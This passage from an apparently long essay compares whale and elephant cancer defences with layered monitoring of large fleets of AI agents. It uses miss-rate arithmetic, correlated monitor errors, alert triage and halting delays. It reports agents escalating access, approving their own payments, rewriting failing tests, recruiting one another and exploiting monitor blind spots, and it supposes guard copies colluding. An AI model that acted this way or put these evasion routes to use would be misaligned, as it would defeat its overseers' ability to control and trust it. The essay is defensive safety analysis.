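| **Total hits** | **2** | **5** | **4** |

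The bowhead cells needed one fewer hit than human cells to become cancerous. They also had lower p53 activity under normal conditions and were no more likely than human cells to die after radiation or ultraviolet light. On this evidence, bowheads don't use the elephant's method of killing damaged cells more readily.

Bowhead whale cells seem to be better at avoiding mutations. Tumours that Firsanov and colleagues grew from bowhead cells contained fewer new mutations than human or mouse tumours, and far fewer large rearrangements of DNA. When the researchers exposed normal cells to a chemical that causes mutations, the number of mutations rose least in the whale cells and most in the mouse cells.

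The researchers traced at least part of this difference to DNA repair. They cut the same gene in cells from bowheads, people, cows and mice, then read the repaired DNA. The most common result in human, cow and mouse cells was a deletion. Bowhead cells had the largest share of unaltered sequences, which suggests that they often rejoined the ends without losing anything. An unaltered sequence could also mean that the cut had failed, but the cutting tool worked about equally well in all four species. Bowhead cells were, however, only about as good as human cells at nucleotide excision repair, which fixes damage such as that from ultraviolet light.

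Bowhead cells contain large amounts of CIRBP, a protein that cells produce in response to cold and other stress. Firsanov and colleagues could barely detect it in most of the other mammals they tested, although humpback whales had a lot and dolphins had some. Adding the bowhead version to human cells improved both main ways of repairing double-strand breaks, and The New York Times (2025) reports that the repair rate doubled. Reducing CIRBP in bowhead cells made repair less efficient and increased deletions. These experiments are stronger evidence that CIRBP aids repair than its high level in bowheads alone, because repair changed when the researchers raised or lowered the protein.

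Extra CIRBP, whether human or bowhead, also reduced the death rate of fruit flies by about a quarter and helped them survive radiation. The human version worked at least as well in the flies, so bowheads probably benefit more from having a lot of CIRBP than from having a special form of it. Human cells that already carried the changes needed for cancer still formed tumours in mice when given extra bowhead CIRBP, but it delayed the tumours' growth.

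A species can have fewer barriers to cancer and still have a lower cancer risk if each hit is rarer. Suppose a human cell line needs five hits to become cancerous and has a 1% lifetime chance of each. Its chance of getting all five is one in 10 billion. A whale cell line that needs only four hits has the same risk if its chance of each is about 0.3%. The whale would need a still lower chance per hit to compensate for having more cells.

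### What the whale results leave open

Fibroblasts may not be representative, because most human cancers begin in epithelial cells, which line organs and other surfaces. Firsanov and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether bowhead epithelial cells also need fewer hits. In *Insights into a long life without cancer*, Paniagua and Joyce (2026) suggest testing whether extra CIRBP protects mice from cancer, which would be a much more direct test than measuring DNA repair in a dish.

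Bowheads may also have barriers to cancer that the experiment did not measure. According to Thomasy, Vincent Lynch's group found that the bowhead genome has an extra copy of *CDKN2C*, a gene that helps control cell division. Lynch thinks the extra copy could make it harder for a potentially cancerous cell to keep dividing. Earlier, *Insights into the Evolution of Longevity from the Bowhead Whale Genome* found gains and losses of genes related to DNA repair and to the control of cell division. A gene's presence doesn't prove that it prevents cancer, but these results make it too early to say that bowheads rely on repair alone.

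Whales' resistance to cancer is less well documented than elephants', since the zoo surveys don't cover great whales. Smaller whales do get cancer. Sulak and colleagues cite a study of belugas in the heavily polluted St Lawrence estuary in Canada, where cancer caused 27% of deaths.

### What stronger defences cost

Too much p53 activity can cause harm. Sulak and colleagues review experiments on mice engineered to have too much of it. Several strains resisted cancer but had other problems, including slow growth, early ageing, short lives and poor fertility. In one experiment, males from the strain with 15 extra copies of the gene were nearly infertile because most of their developing sperm cells died. Males with two extra copies produced malformed sperm, and males with one extra copy were fertile.

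"Super p53" mice avoided these problems. They had one or two extra copies of *TP53* with the gene's normal control sequences, so their cells could regulate the extra copies like the original ones. They resisted tumours, aged normally and were fertile. Mice with about 30% of the usual amount of MDM2 also had high p53 activity without ageing early.

Sulak and colleagues infer that extra copies of the gene start to cause harm above about two or three, and that they cause less harm when the gene is regulated normally. This threshold is uncertain because the 15-copy mice also had an artificial switch controlling the gene, so their infertility may have come from poor regulation as well as from the number of copies. But the comparison suggests that a defence can be stronger without harming healthy cells, as long as it stays inactive until there is damage.

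Elephants may have avoided the drawback in a similar way. The first retrogene was probably inactive, and it acquired its early stop signal before it multiplied. By the time some copies became active, they could no longer switch on p53's target genes by themselves. It is unknown whether the extra copies have other drawbacks.

Cancer defences can also take energy away from growth or reproduction. Tollis and colleagues argue that strong defences would do little for a mouse, which will probably die of something else before it develops cancer. An elephant takes many years to grow and raise its young, so it has more to gain from preventing cancers in later life.

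These costs may help explain why large animals don't simply accumulate more tumour-suppressor genes, which protect against cancer. In Sulak and colleagues' survey of 61 genomes, bowhead and minke whales had a single *TP53* gene and no retrogenes, while some bats and the lesser hedgehog tenrec, a small mammal from Madagascar, had at least one retrogene. Lynch told Thomasy that many other tumour-suppressor genes had duplicated in the common ancestor of elephants, hyraxes and manatees, yet today's hyraxes weigh only about 3 kg. Hyraxes had much larger extinct relatives, so the duplicates might once have been useful. Still, the number of these genes is a poor predictor of an animal's size or resistance to cancer.

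### Removing suspect cells or lowering the error rate

Elephants and bowhead whales keep the cancer risk per cell low in different ways. Elephants remove suspect cells early, before they can collect more mutations, while bowheads acquire fewer mutations. The rough equivalents for AI are stopping suspicious instances and training a model that rarely defects.

The body can kill a damaged cell only if it detects the damage, so an undetected mutation can remain in the cell and its descendants. The body also has to replace many of the cells it kills, and each replacement requires a division that could introduce new mutations. Firsanov and colleagues doubt that extra apoptosis would slow ageing, whereas better DNA repair could explain both the bowhead's long life and its apparent resistance to cancer.

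Repair keeps useful cells alive, but it can be hard to improve because it takes many proteins working together. *DNA damage—how and why we age?* warns that producing more of just one of them doesn't always help and can do harm. CIRBP is an encouraging exception, at least in cultured cells and flies.

Some small animals have also evolved better DNA repair. *Molecular evolution of animal aging* describes a comparison of 20 rodent species with maximum lifespans from 3 to over 40 years. The longer-lived species were much better at repairing double-strand breaks. Paniagua and Joyce add that bats and long-lived rockfish show signs of natural selection on DNA repair genes. This evidence links repair to long life rather than large size, so it doesn't show that most large animals use the bowhead's strategy.

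The strategies can also work together. Elephant cells that stop dividing may have time to repair their DNA instead of dying. Bowhead cells have better repair, but they still stop dividing after heavy radiation, as human cells do. This gives them a way to contain damage they fail to fix.

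## How much more protection does a thousandfold larger population need?

A blue whale has roughly a thousand times as many cells as a person. In *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling*, Caulin, Graham and colleagues (2015) calculated how much better than human cells the whale's cells would have to resist cancer for its risk to match a person's. They chose colon cancer because earlier researchers had found a simple equation that closely matches its rates in people.

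### The risk for a whale with human cells

The lining of the colon renews itself from *stem cells*, which sit in millions of tiny pits called crypts. In the equation, devised by Calabrese and Shibata, cancer begins once any line of stem cells has collected all the necessary hits:

P(cancer) = 1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − u)^d)^k)^(Nm)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a person |
|---|---|---|
| u | Chance that one cell division causes a particular hit | 3 in a million |
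| d | Number of divisions since birth, at one every four days | About 8,200 by age 90 |
| k | Number of hits needed for cancer | 6 |
| N | Stem cells in each crypt | 8 |
| m | Crypts in the colon | 15 million |

The innermost part, (1 − u)^d, is the chance that a line of cells goes 90 years without a particular hit. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the line gets that hit, about 2.4%. The chance of getting all six hits is 0.024^6, or about 2 in 10 billion. A person has 120 million of these lines (N × m), so the expected number that turn cancerous is 0.025, and the lifetime risk is about 2.5%. The American Cancer Society's figure is 5.3%, so the equation gives about half the real risk.

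A whale with human cells but a thousand times as many crypts would have about 25 cancerous lines by age 90, so its risk would be practically 100%. Caulin and colleagues calculate that more than half of such whales would have colon cancer by 50 and all of them by 80, which is implausible for animals that can live for over a century.

### Why a small improvement is enough

As long as the chance of each hit is small, the expected number of cancers is close to Nm × (ud)^k, where u is the mutation rate and k is the number of hits. With six hits, a 3.2-fold lower mutation rate divides the expected number of cancers by 3.2^6, or about 1,070, so it can offset a thousandfold increase in cells. Slower cell division works equally well because it lowers d.

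Each extra required hit cuts the expected number of cancers to 2.4% of its previous value, a reduction by a factor of about 41. One extra hit is therefore too few to offset a thousandfold larger population, but two are slightly more than enough.

| Change to the whale's cells | Risk of colon cancer by age 90 |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One stem cell per crypt instead of eight | 96% |
| One extra hit | About 45% |
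| Mutation rate 3.2 times lower | About 2.4% |
| One division every 13 days instead of every 4 | 2.2% |
| Two extra hits | 1.5% |

Having fewer stem cells hardly helps, because the expected number of cancers falls only in proportion to the number of cells.

A second model lets lines of cells die out. The number of stem cells stays constant, and each cell in a new generation descends from a randomly chosen cell in the previous one, so a line with several hits may leave no descendants. In this model, a person's risk is 0.4% and the whale's is just over 25%. The expected number of cancers is only about 70 times higher in the whale, and requiring one more hit for cancer lowers its risk to 0.6%. A 2.3-fold lower mutation rate is also enough protection. These figures are rough because a 0.4% risk is only about four cancers per 1,000 simulated colons.

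Real animals may well have changed by this much. One study that Caulin and colleagues cite estimated that the mutation rate is 3.6 times lower in humans than in mice, although published estimates for human cells vary a hundredfold. There is less evidence that large animals need extra hits. Caulin and colleagues compared eight mammals and found no more tumour-suppressor genes in the larger species than in the smaller ones. In the later laboratory experiment, bowhead cells needed fewer hits than human cells.

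### The same arithmetic for safeguards

An AI developer can put several *layers* between an agent and serious harm, each a safeguard that a harmful act must get past before it does damage. A layer might be a monitor that reads the agent's actions, or a person who approves payments. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful acts that it fails to stop. If the layers fail independently:

Unstopped defections per day ≈ N × p × q^k

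Suppose each instance has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting on a given day, and each layer of protection misses 10% of the defections that reach it. A million instances produce one defection a day, and three layers let through one in a thousand of them, or one every thousand days. A billion instances produce a thousand defections a day, so keeping the rate at one missed defection every thousand days takes six layers, which let through one in a million.

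So three more layers offset a thousandfold larger fleet, just as two more hits offset the whale's greater size. The number depends on what share of defections each layer misses. If each missed half, the developer would need ten extra layers instead of three.

The other option is to improve the layers already in place. How much better they have to be depends on how many there are:

| Independent layers | Reduction needed in each miss rate to offset a thousandfold larger fleet |
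|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 32-fold |
| 3 | 10-fold |
| 6 | 3.2-fold |

Because cancer takes six hits, the whale needs only a 3.2-fold improvement in its protection against each one. A developer that relies on one monitor would have to make that monitor a thousand times better to offset a thousandfold increase in copies.

### When every layer has the same blind spot

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose all of them read the same activity log, and one defection in 10,000 uses a tool that the log doesn't record. No layer can catch that defection, however well it reads the log.

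| Layers | A billion instances, independent layers | A billion instances, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 a day | 1.1 a day |
| 6 | 1 every 1,000 days | 1 every 10 days |
| 12 | 1 every billion days | 1 every 10 days |

Adding layers beyond the sixth makes almost no difference. The larger fleet produces a thousand defections a day, and one in 10,000 of them gets through no matter how many layers the developer adds.

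In a fleet of a million instances with three layers, the blind spot raises the rate of unstopped defections from one every 1,000 days to one every 910, so the operator would probably never notice it. The blind spot causes a tenth of the unstopped defections in that fleet, but 99% of them in a fleet of a billion with six layers.

A blind spot shared by all the layers acts like a single layer, so it has to shrink in proportion as the fleet grows. To get back to one unstopped defection every thousand days, the developer would have to shrink the blind spot about a hundredfold, so that it lets through at most one defection in a million. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three million staged defections, with none getting past every layer.

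Reliability engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, especially in nuclear power, where backup systems are worth little if the same fault disables all of them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modelling it to a 1975 study of reactor safety. The simplest method is the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables every component in the group, while the rest are independent. For k layers with miss rate q, the chance that all of them miss is:

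βq + ((1 − β)q)^k

Adding layers shrinks the second term but not the first. In the example above, β is only 0.1%, because the shared blind spot accounts for one in a thousand of each layer's misses. If β were 5%, at least one defection in 200 would get through no matter how many layers there were, or at least five a day for the fleet of a billion.

The model is crude because it assumes components fail either independently or all together. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* also describes an alpha model, which gives separate probabilities for exactly two components failing together, exactly three, and so on. That model would suit a software update that disables four of six monitors. For either model, engineers must identify what the components share, such as their design, maintenance or surroundings. For AI safeguards, these would include the weights, training data, logs and the staff who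 configure the monitors.

### Programs written separately still fail together

A natural way to avoid shared blind spots is to have different people build each safeguard. Software engineers once hoped that this would make programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in the 1980s. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

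Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million simulated inputs. The programs were reliable, and six of them never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Four of the students made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which was false in borderline cases because the computer rounded its numbers. The students also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. According to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, apparently unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, could also make them fail on the same input.

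Redundancy still helped a good deal. According to the reply, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 0.004%. That is nearly a 20-fold improvement, but independent failures would have given roughly 600-fold. The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned against inferring that the technique never works. They concluded that an estimate based on independence could be far too optimistic.

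*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents built on 23 models, which wrote programs in three languages from the original specification. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

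Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68% of the trios never failed, but the others failed about 416 times each, more than the average program did on its own. In those trios, two of the three programs had made the same mistake, so voting gave no protection.

Adding more voters doesn't solve this. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covered 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and voting among five gave 44%. When all five came from the same model, the figure fell to 24%. The programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest size allowed. This is discouraging for safeguards against rare misbehaviour, which is also likely to arise in unusual situations.

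### AI checkers share one another's errors

If several layers are AI monitors, how much they protect depends on how often their underlying models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one time in three expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

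A model tends to approve mistakes that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias towards models whose answers resembled the judge's, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

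Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI monitors could become less useful as backups for one another even as each one improves.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about this many independent ones:

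k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. People also disagree about many of these items, so the correlation might be lower for clear rule violations.

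For two monitors, it is possible to calculate exactly how often both will miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula, given here for two monitors with the same miss rate q:

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

In one test, 15 open models judged whether statements were true. When their verdicts were read from their internal activity, the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. The table uses the lower figure.

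| Miss rate of each monitor | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with a correlation of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.026% |

With a correlation of 0.26, a second monitor can cut misses by at most about a factor of four, however accurate both monitors are. When misses are rare, the correlation plays the same role as β. The blind spot of β = 0.1% assumed in the earlier example may therefore be far too small for a stack of similar AI monitors.

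Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different companies, a common remedy, made little difference. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Choosing a more accurate monitor would usually be better than choosing one just because it comes from a different family.

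Judging statements is very different from monitoring an agent's work, and nobody has published comparable correlations for monitors that look for defection. Different kinds of safeguards may also be less likely to fail together. A spending limit that the bank enforces doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, so there is no obvious reason for it to fail on the same cases as an AI monitor. But the two could still fail together, for example if the same administrator can switch off both.

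### Where the comparison with cells breaks down

The whale calculation treats hits as accidents. A mutation is no more likely to occur where the immune system won't notice it, but an agent that wants to avoid detection may look for such a place. Suppose one defecting agent in a hundred knows about the blind spot in the log and uses it. In the fleet of a billion, at least ten defections a day then get through instead of one every ten days, even though each layer still catches ordinary defections as well as before.

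Agents can also pass on what they learn. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. If a defector finds a way past a layer and shares it, that layer's miss rate could rise from 10% to nearly 100% for every agent that reads the message. Something loosely similar happens in cancer when a cell with a few hits multiplies, giving the next hit many more cells to occur in. Caulin and colleagues leave this out of their models, along with any cooperation between cells, and acknowledge that it could greatly shorten the time a cancer takes to develop, so the calculation may be too optimistic even for whales. Unlike cells, agents could also read a description of the defences against them and plan a way round them.

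AI misbehaviour can also take fewer steps than cancer, which takes several hits, usually over decades. An agent with the right password can leak a file in a single action. The exponent k in the cancer equation comes from how cells work, but a developer gets the equivalent exponent only by building layers of protection and making sure each can act before the damage is done.

Shared flaws may be the most important difference, since every copy of a model starts with all the flaws in its weights. According to the cancer equation, if every cell in a person's colon began life with one of the six hits, the risk of colon cancer by age 90 would rise from 2.5% to 64%. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome are similarly born with a cancer-promoting mutation in their cells. A flaw in a model's weights could likewise raise the chance of defection in every instance, or make a defection harder to recognise for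 every copy used as a monitor.

False alarms usually do much less harm to AI developers than to the body. Killing cells too readily can seriously harm the body, as it did in the mice with overactive p53. Stopping a suspect instance usually wastes only a little computing time, and a new instance can start the task again from a clean context. The developer can also keep the record and find out what went wrong. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can be very disruptive, but in most office work a developer can stop agents on much weaker evidence than a body needs to kill a cell. This should allow lower miss rates, though it does nothing about defections that no layer detects.

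### Can copies keep one another in check?

A larger fleet also contains more AIs that could stop a misbehaving one. The blog post *"Redundant" AI alignment* examines whether a group of superhuman AIs that are probably loyal to people could shut down a member that goes out of control. Each AI's capability is drawn at random, and the others succeed if their combined strength is greater than the capability of that member.

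The result depends on how well they work together. If they can't cooperate at all, only the strongest AI matters, because no single opponent can stop it. Adding more AIs then gives no protection, and it makes things worse if more capable AIs are more likely to go out of control. If they cooperate perfectly, their capabilities add up, and a larger group is almost always safer. For cases in between, the post gives the combined strength of M helpers as:

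a × M^(−c) × (sum of their capabilities)

The cost of collaboration, c, runs from 0 for perfect cooperation to 1 for none. The factor a is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching, which is more likely according to the post, since an AI could hide its intentions until a good moment.

The post assumes that each AI has about a 5% chance of going out of control and uses many values of a and c. When the AIs have fairly similar capabilities, the chance of catastrophe is very probably below 15% with ten AIs and below 1% with 200. Once a long period of uneven improvement has made a few AIs far more capable than the rest, the chance can easily exceed 10% even with 200. The post therefore recommends redundancy mainly for the early years of superhuman AI.

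Copies of one model should do well by this measure because they all have the same capability. M copies can stop a single defector if a × M^(1−c) is greater than 1. With a at 0.37, the post's middle estimate, and c at 0.5, eight copies are enough. If cooperation is very inefficient, with c at 0.9, it takes more than 20,000 copies, which a large fleet could still provide.

But this assumes that the other copies are loyal. If each of ten AIs independently has a 5% chance of going out of control, the chance that all ten do is about one in 10 trillion. If the cause is a flaw in weights that all ten share, the chance could be as high as 5%, and adding more copies wouldn't lower it. The post explicitly excludes AIs that hide their intentions and then help one another escape. It also assumes that the other copies notice the defector and want to stop it. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents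 knew what the others were doing and none alerted a human.

Whether copies make good guards depends on why the model misbehaves. Suppose an agent rewrites a failing test because it has a deadline and can't find the bug. A second copy that has no deadline and is told to look for forbidden changes has a good chance of spotting the edit. Noticing that a file has changed is much easier than fixing the bug, and the second copy isn't in the situation that led the first to defect. This difference in context makes the two copies somewhat independent even though their weights are identical.

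That independence is weaker if the guard relies on the agent's own account. This is why Anthropic's reasoning-based monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. A guard that is shown only the agent's actions might avoid this error, but it would lose useful evidence about what the agent intended.

If the model has a harmful goal in every context, a copy that guards it has that goal too. The guard might report minor offences to appear trustworthy and let serious ones through, and a developer who measured its miss rate on the minor ones would greatly overestimate the protection. Copies are a reasonable defence against misbehaviour that particular situations trigger, but a developer shouldn't count them as an independent layer of protection against a goal they might all share.

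## What monitoring would keep the risk flat as deployment grows?

If a fleet grows tenfold and each agent is as likely to defect as before, the safeguards must cut the share of defections they miss to a tenth of what it was to keep total harm from rising. With several independent layers, a modest improvement in each could achieve this. But a layer will miss more defections if monitors see a smaller share of the agents' work, people have time to read a smaller share of the alerts, or stopping an agent takes longer. All of these become more likely as the fleet grows.

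### From permissions to shutdown

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers but needs a manager's approval before sending money to a new bank account. A payment to a new account is overdue and the manager is away, so the agent fills in the approval itself and pays. Six kinds of safeguard could prevent this or limit the damage.

| Layer | What it sees | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | The type of action, such as approving an account | Instantly |
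| Check before an action | One proposed action and some of the work before it | Within seconds, before the action takes effect |
| Review of the whole trajectory by another model | Everything the agent read, wrote and did | Minutes to hours afterwards |
| Detection of patterns across instances | Counts of similar events in the whole fleet | Once enough of them have happened |
| Human review | A small number of flagged trajectories, and whatever the reviewer can find out | Minutes to days afterwards |
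| Halting | The findings of the other layers | Minutes to days after a decision |

The simplest safeguard is to give the agent no power to approve accounts. A fixed rule like this needs no judgement and works as well for a billion agents as for one. It fails when the settings allow more than anyone intended. At OpenAI, many research agents shared one login for the internal package store, and a flaw in the store let them turn it into an administrator's login. OpenAI stopped giving the shared login to new research work in early July 2026, but the agents soon found other flaws.

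A check before an action can rely on a model's judgement. In Codex's auto-review mode, a second model examines any tool call that needs extra permissions, and can block it if it looks risky or refer it to the user for confirmation. Such a check can miss harm that builds up over several ordinary steps. For example, if an agent fills in the approval for a payment on Monday and makes the payment on Tuesday, the payment looks fine when checked by itself.

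A model that reviews the whole trajectory would see both steps, but probably after the payment had gone through. That delay is acceptable if the bank can reverse the payment. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and code review.

None of these layers would detect that 400 other agents had approved their own payments the same morning. Counting similar events across the fleet could reveal this, and might help staff find a common cause, such as a broken approval form. Counting works less well if the same cause makes agents misbehave in many different ways.

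Human reviewers can learn things that aren't in the record, for example by phoning the manager. They can also misjudge what they find, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 when they learned of the agents' message board and let the test continue.

Halting can mean stopping one agent, every agent on one kind of task, or the whole fleet. It takes longer if nobody has a complete list of where the copies are running. OpenAI stopped the hacking test soon after investigating the alert of 19 July. Staff reported by 23 July that all work using that family of research models had shut down, but on 29 July they shut down one more version that they had since found. This happened inside a single company during an emergency. Stopping a model that thousands of businesses rely on would be harder and could itself do a lot of damage, so a developer needs to be able to stop the affected part of the fleet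 without stopping the rest.

### A million alerts a day

Suppose a fleet runs a billion trajectories a day, and one in a million is a defection. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of the defections and flags one in 1,000 harmless trajectories.

| | Defections | Harmless trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Total per day | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | About 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 1,100 is a real defection, because the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless trajectories and there are a million harmless trajectories for every defection.

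If each alert takes ten minutes to review, one reviewer can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, and the developer would need about 21,000 reviewers at work every day. Each would see a real defection about once every 23 days, which would make it hard to stay attentive.

The share of alerts that are real doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, but it falls as the model defects less often. A fleet with a million trajectories a day would have about one defection and 1,000 alerts. If training made defection ten times rarer, only about one alert in 11,000 would be real, and reviewers would have nearly as many alerts to read as before.

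### Adding a more careful second stage

A developer can have a stronger model review each flagged trajectory before a person sees it. Suppose this second stage recognises 90% of the real cases it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones. The last row of the table adds a third stage with the same accuracy.

| Stages before human review | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Reviewers needed |
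|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 21,000 |
| Two | 810 | 10,000 | 1 in 13 | 225 |
| Three | 729 | 100 | 7 in 8 | 17 |

The second stage reads only a thousandth of the trajectories, so using 100 times as much computing power on each one as the first stage does would add only 10% to the total computing power used for monitoring.

Each stage also discards some real cases. Of the day's 1,000 defections, 100 never reach a person if there is one stage, and 271 never do if there are three. A developer might therefore use three stages for minor rule-breaking and one or two for actions that could do serious harm.

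The 99% figure is also harder to achieve than it seems, because it has to hold for trajectories the first monitor has already flagged. A second stage that clears nearly all ordinary work may do much worse on these. It can also discard real cases, as the second stage did with most of them in two of Anthropic's tests. To learn how many real cases reach a person, a developer needs to run planted cases through all the stages together, starting with the first.

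Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's two-stage search of 481 million transcripts. Simple signs such as web addresses narrowed the search to 1.9% of the transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample for estimating the miss rate. The search also took place after the incidents, too late to prevent any of them.

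### If the number of reviewers stays fixed

Suppose a developer has the two-stage system and 225 reviewers, who together can read about 10,800 alerts a day. The fleet then grows while the team stays the same size, and the reviewers read a random sample of the alerts.

| Trajectories a day | Defections | Real alerts sent to the team | Real alerts the team reads | Defections nobody reads about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
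| 1 billion | 1,000 | 810 | 810 | 190 |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 8,100 | 810 | 9,190 |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 81,000 | 810 | 99,190 |

When the fleet grows tenfold, the number of defections that no person reads about grows 48-fold. The monitors are as accurate as before, but the team that reads their alerts was already at full capacity and can't read any of the additional ones.

Better filtering helps only up to a point. At 10 billion trajectories a day, the 8,100 real alerts would leave the team time for only 2,700 false ones, so the second stage would have to let through one harmless trajectory in 3,700 instead of one in 100. At 100 billion, the real alerts alone would be more than seven times what the team could read, so even a system with no false alarms wouldn't be enough.

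The team can avoid some of this work by handling alerts in groups. If 400 agents approved their own payments because of one broken form, a reviewer can study the form instead of reading 400 trajectories. The team can also check the monitors with a random sample of 1,000 alerts, which is enough to estimate the share that are real to within about three percentage points, whether there are ten thousand alerts or ten million. Measuring false alarms therefore doesn't have to take more work as the fleet grows, although deciding individual cases does.

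How the system handles unread alerts matters even more. A backlog lets defections through if the agent keeps working until somebody objects, but delays harmless work if the system pauses the agent until somebody clears it. In the fleet of 10 billion, about 97,000 alerts a day would go unread, so pausing those agents would interrupt about one task in 100,000, which most customers could tolerate. Pausing can prevent an agent's next action, but it can't undo one the agent has already taken.

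### Coverage and speed

A monitor can't catch misbehaviour in traffic it doesn't cover. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and estimated that it could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). OpenAI had said in March that it monitored over 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The two figures cover different kinds of work at different times, so they don't necessarily conflict, but a claim about coverage depends heavily on what the company counts.

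The table gives the number of missed defections out of every 1,000, if defections are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work.

| Share of work monitored | Monitor misses 10% | Monitor misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 325 | 258 |
| 94% | 154 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 101 | 11 |

At 75% coverage, making the monitor ten times better prevents only about a fifth of the misses. Even a perfect monitor would miss one defection in four, because a quarter of the work is unmonitored. If nothing else protects that work, its share of the total has to shrink tenfold each time the fleet grows tenfold to keep the risk flat. This is difficult because the last few per cent is often unusual setups that somebody has to connect to the monitor one at a time. OpenAI now says it aims to monitor the written reasoning in all work where a model has access to tools.

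Fast detection achieves little if the response is slow. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which an agent used a network service to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, about nine tenths of the total delay.

When one fault affects many agents at once, the damage grows with both the number of agents and how long it takes to stop them. Suppose a faulty update reaches 10,000 agents, and each then takes one harmful action every ten minutes. If stopping them takes an hour, they take 60,000 harmful actions. If the update reaches 100,000 agents, staff have to stop them within six minutes to keep the damage the same. People can rarely investigate and decide that quickly, so a larger fleet needs either automatic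 stops or a limit on how many agents one fault can reach.

Delay is worse when agents recruit one another. The number of agents on OpenAI's message board grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour. At that pace, the number would grow nearly fourfold during an hour's delay and about 40-fold during the delay in Rein's example.

Counting alerts across the fleet is one part of monitoring that works better as the fleet grows. With two stages and a billion trajectories, about 10,800 alerts reach the team on an ordinary day. If a common cause makes 500 more agents defect, the team gets about 400 more alerts, a 4% rise that it could mistake for normal variation. The rise is easier to see if software sorts the alerts into 1,000 kinds, which average 11 alerts a day each. If the 400 extra alerts are all of one kind and arrive evenly over the day, about 17 will arrive in the first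 hour, when the usual number is less than one. Stopping the agents within two hours would prevent over 90% of the defections. In a larger fleet, the same fault would produce more alerts per hour, so the team could detect it sooner.

### Limiting the damage from one event

Some measures don't make defection rarer or easier to detect but limit how many agents one event can involve.

**Separate environments.** If each group of 1,000 agents has its own files, logins and network, a stolen password or a message from a defector can't reach agents outside the group. As the fleet grows, the developer should add groups of the same size. This helps prevent harms that need thousands of agents acting together, as long as no shared service like OpenAI's package store connects the groups. It doesn't keep the expected number of incidents flat.

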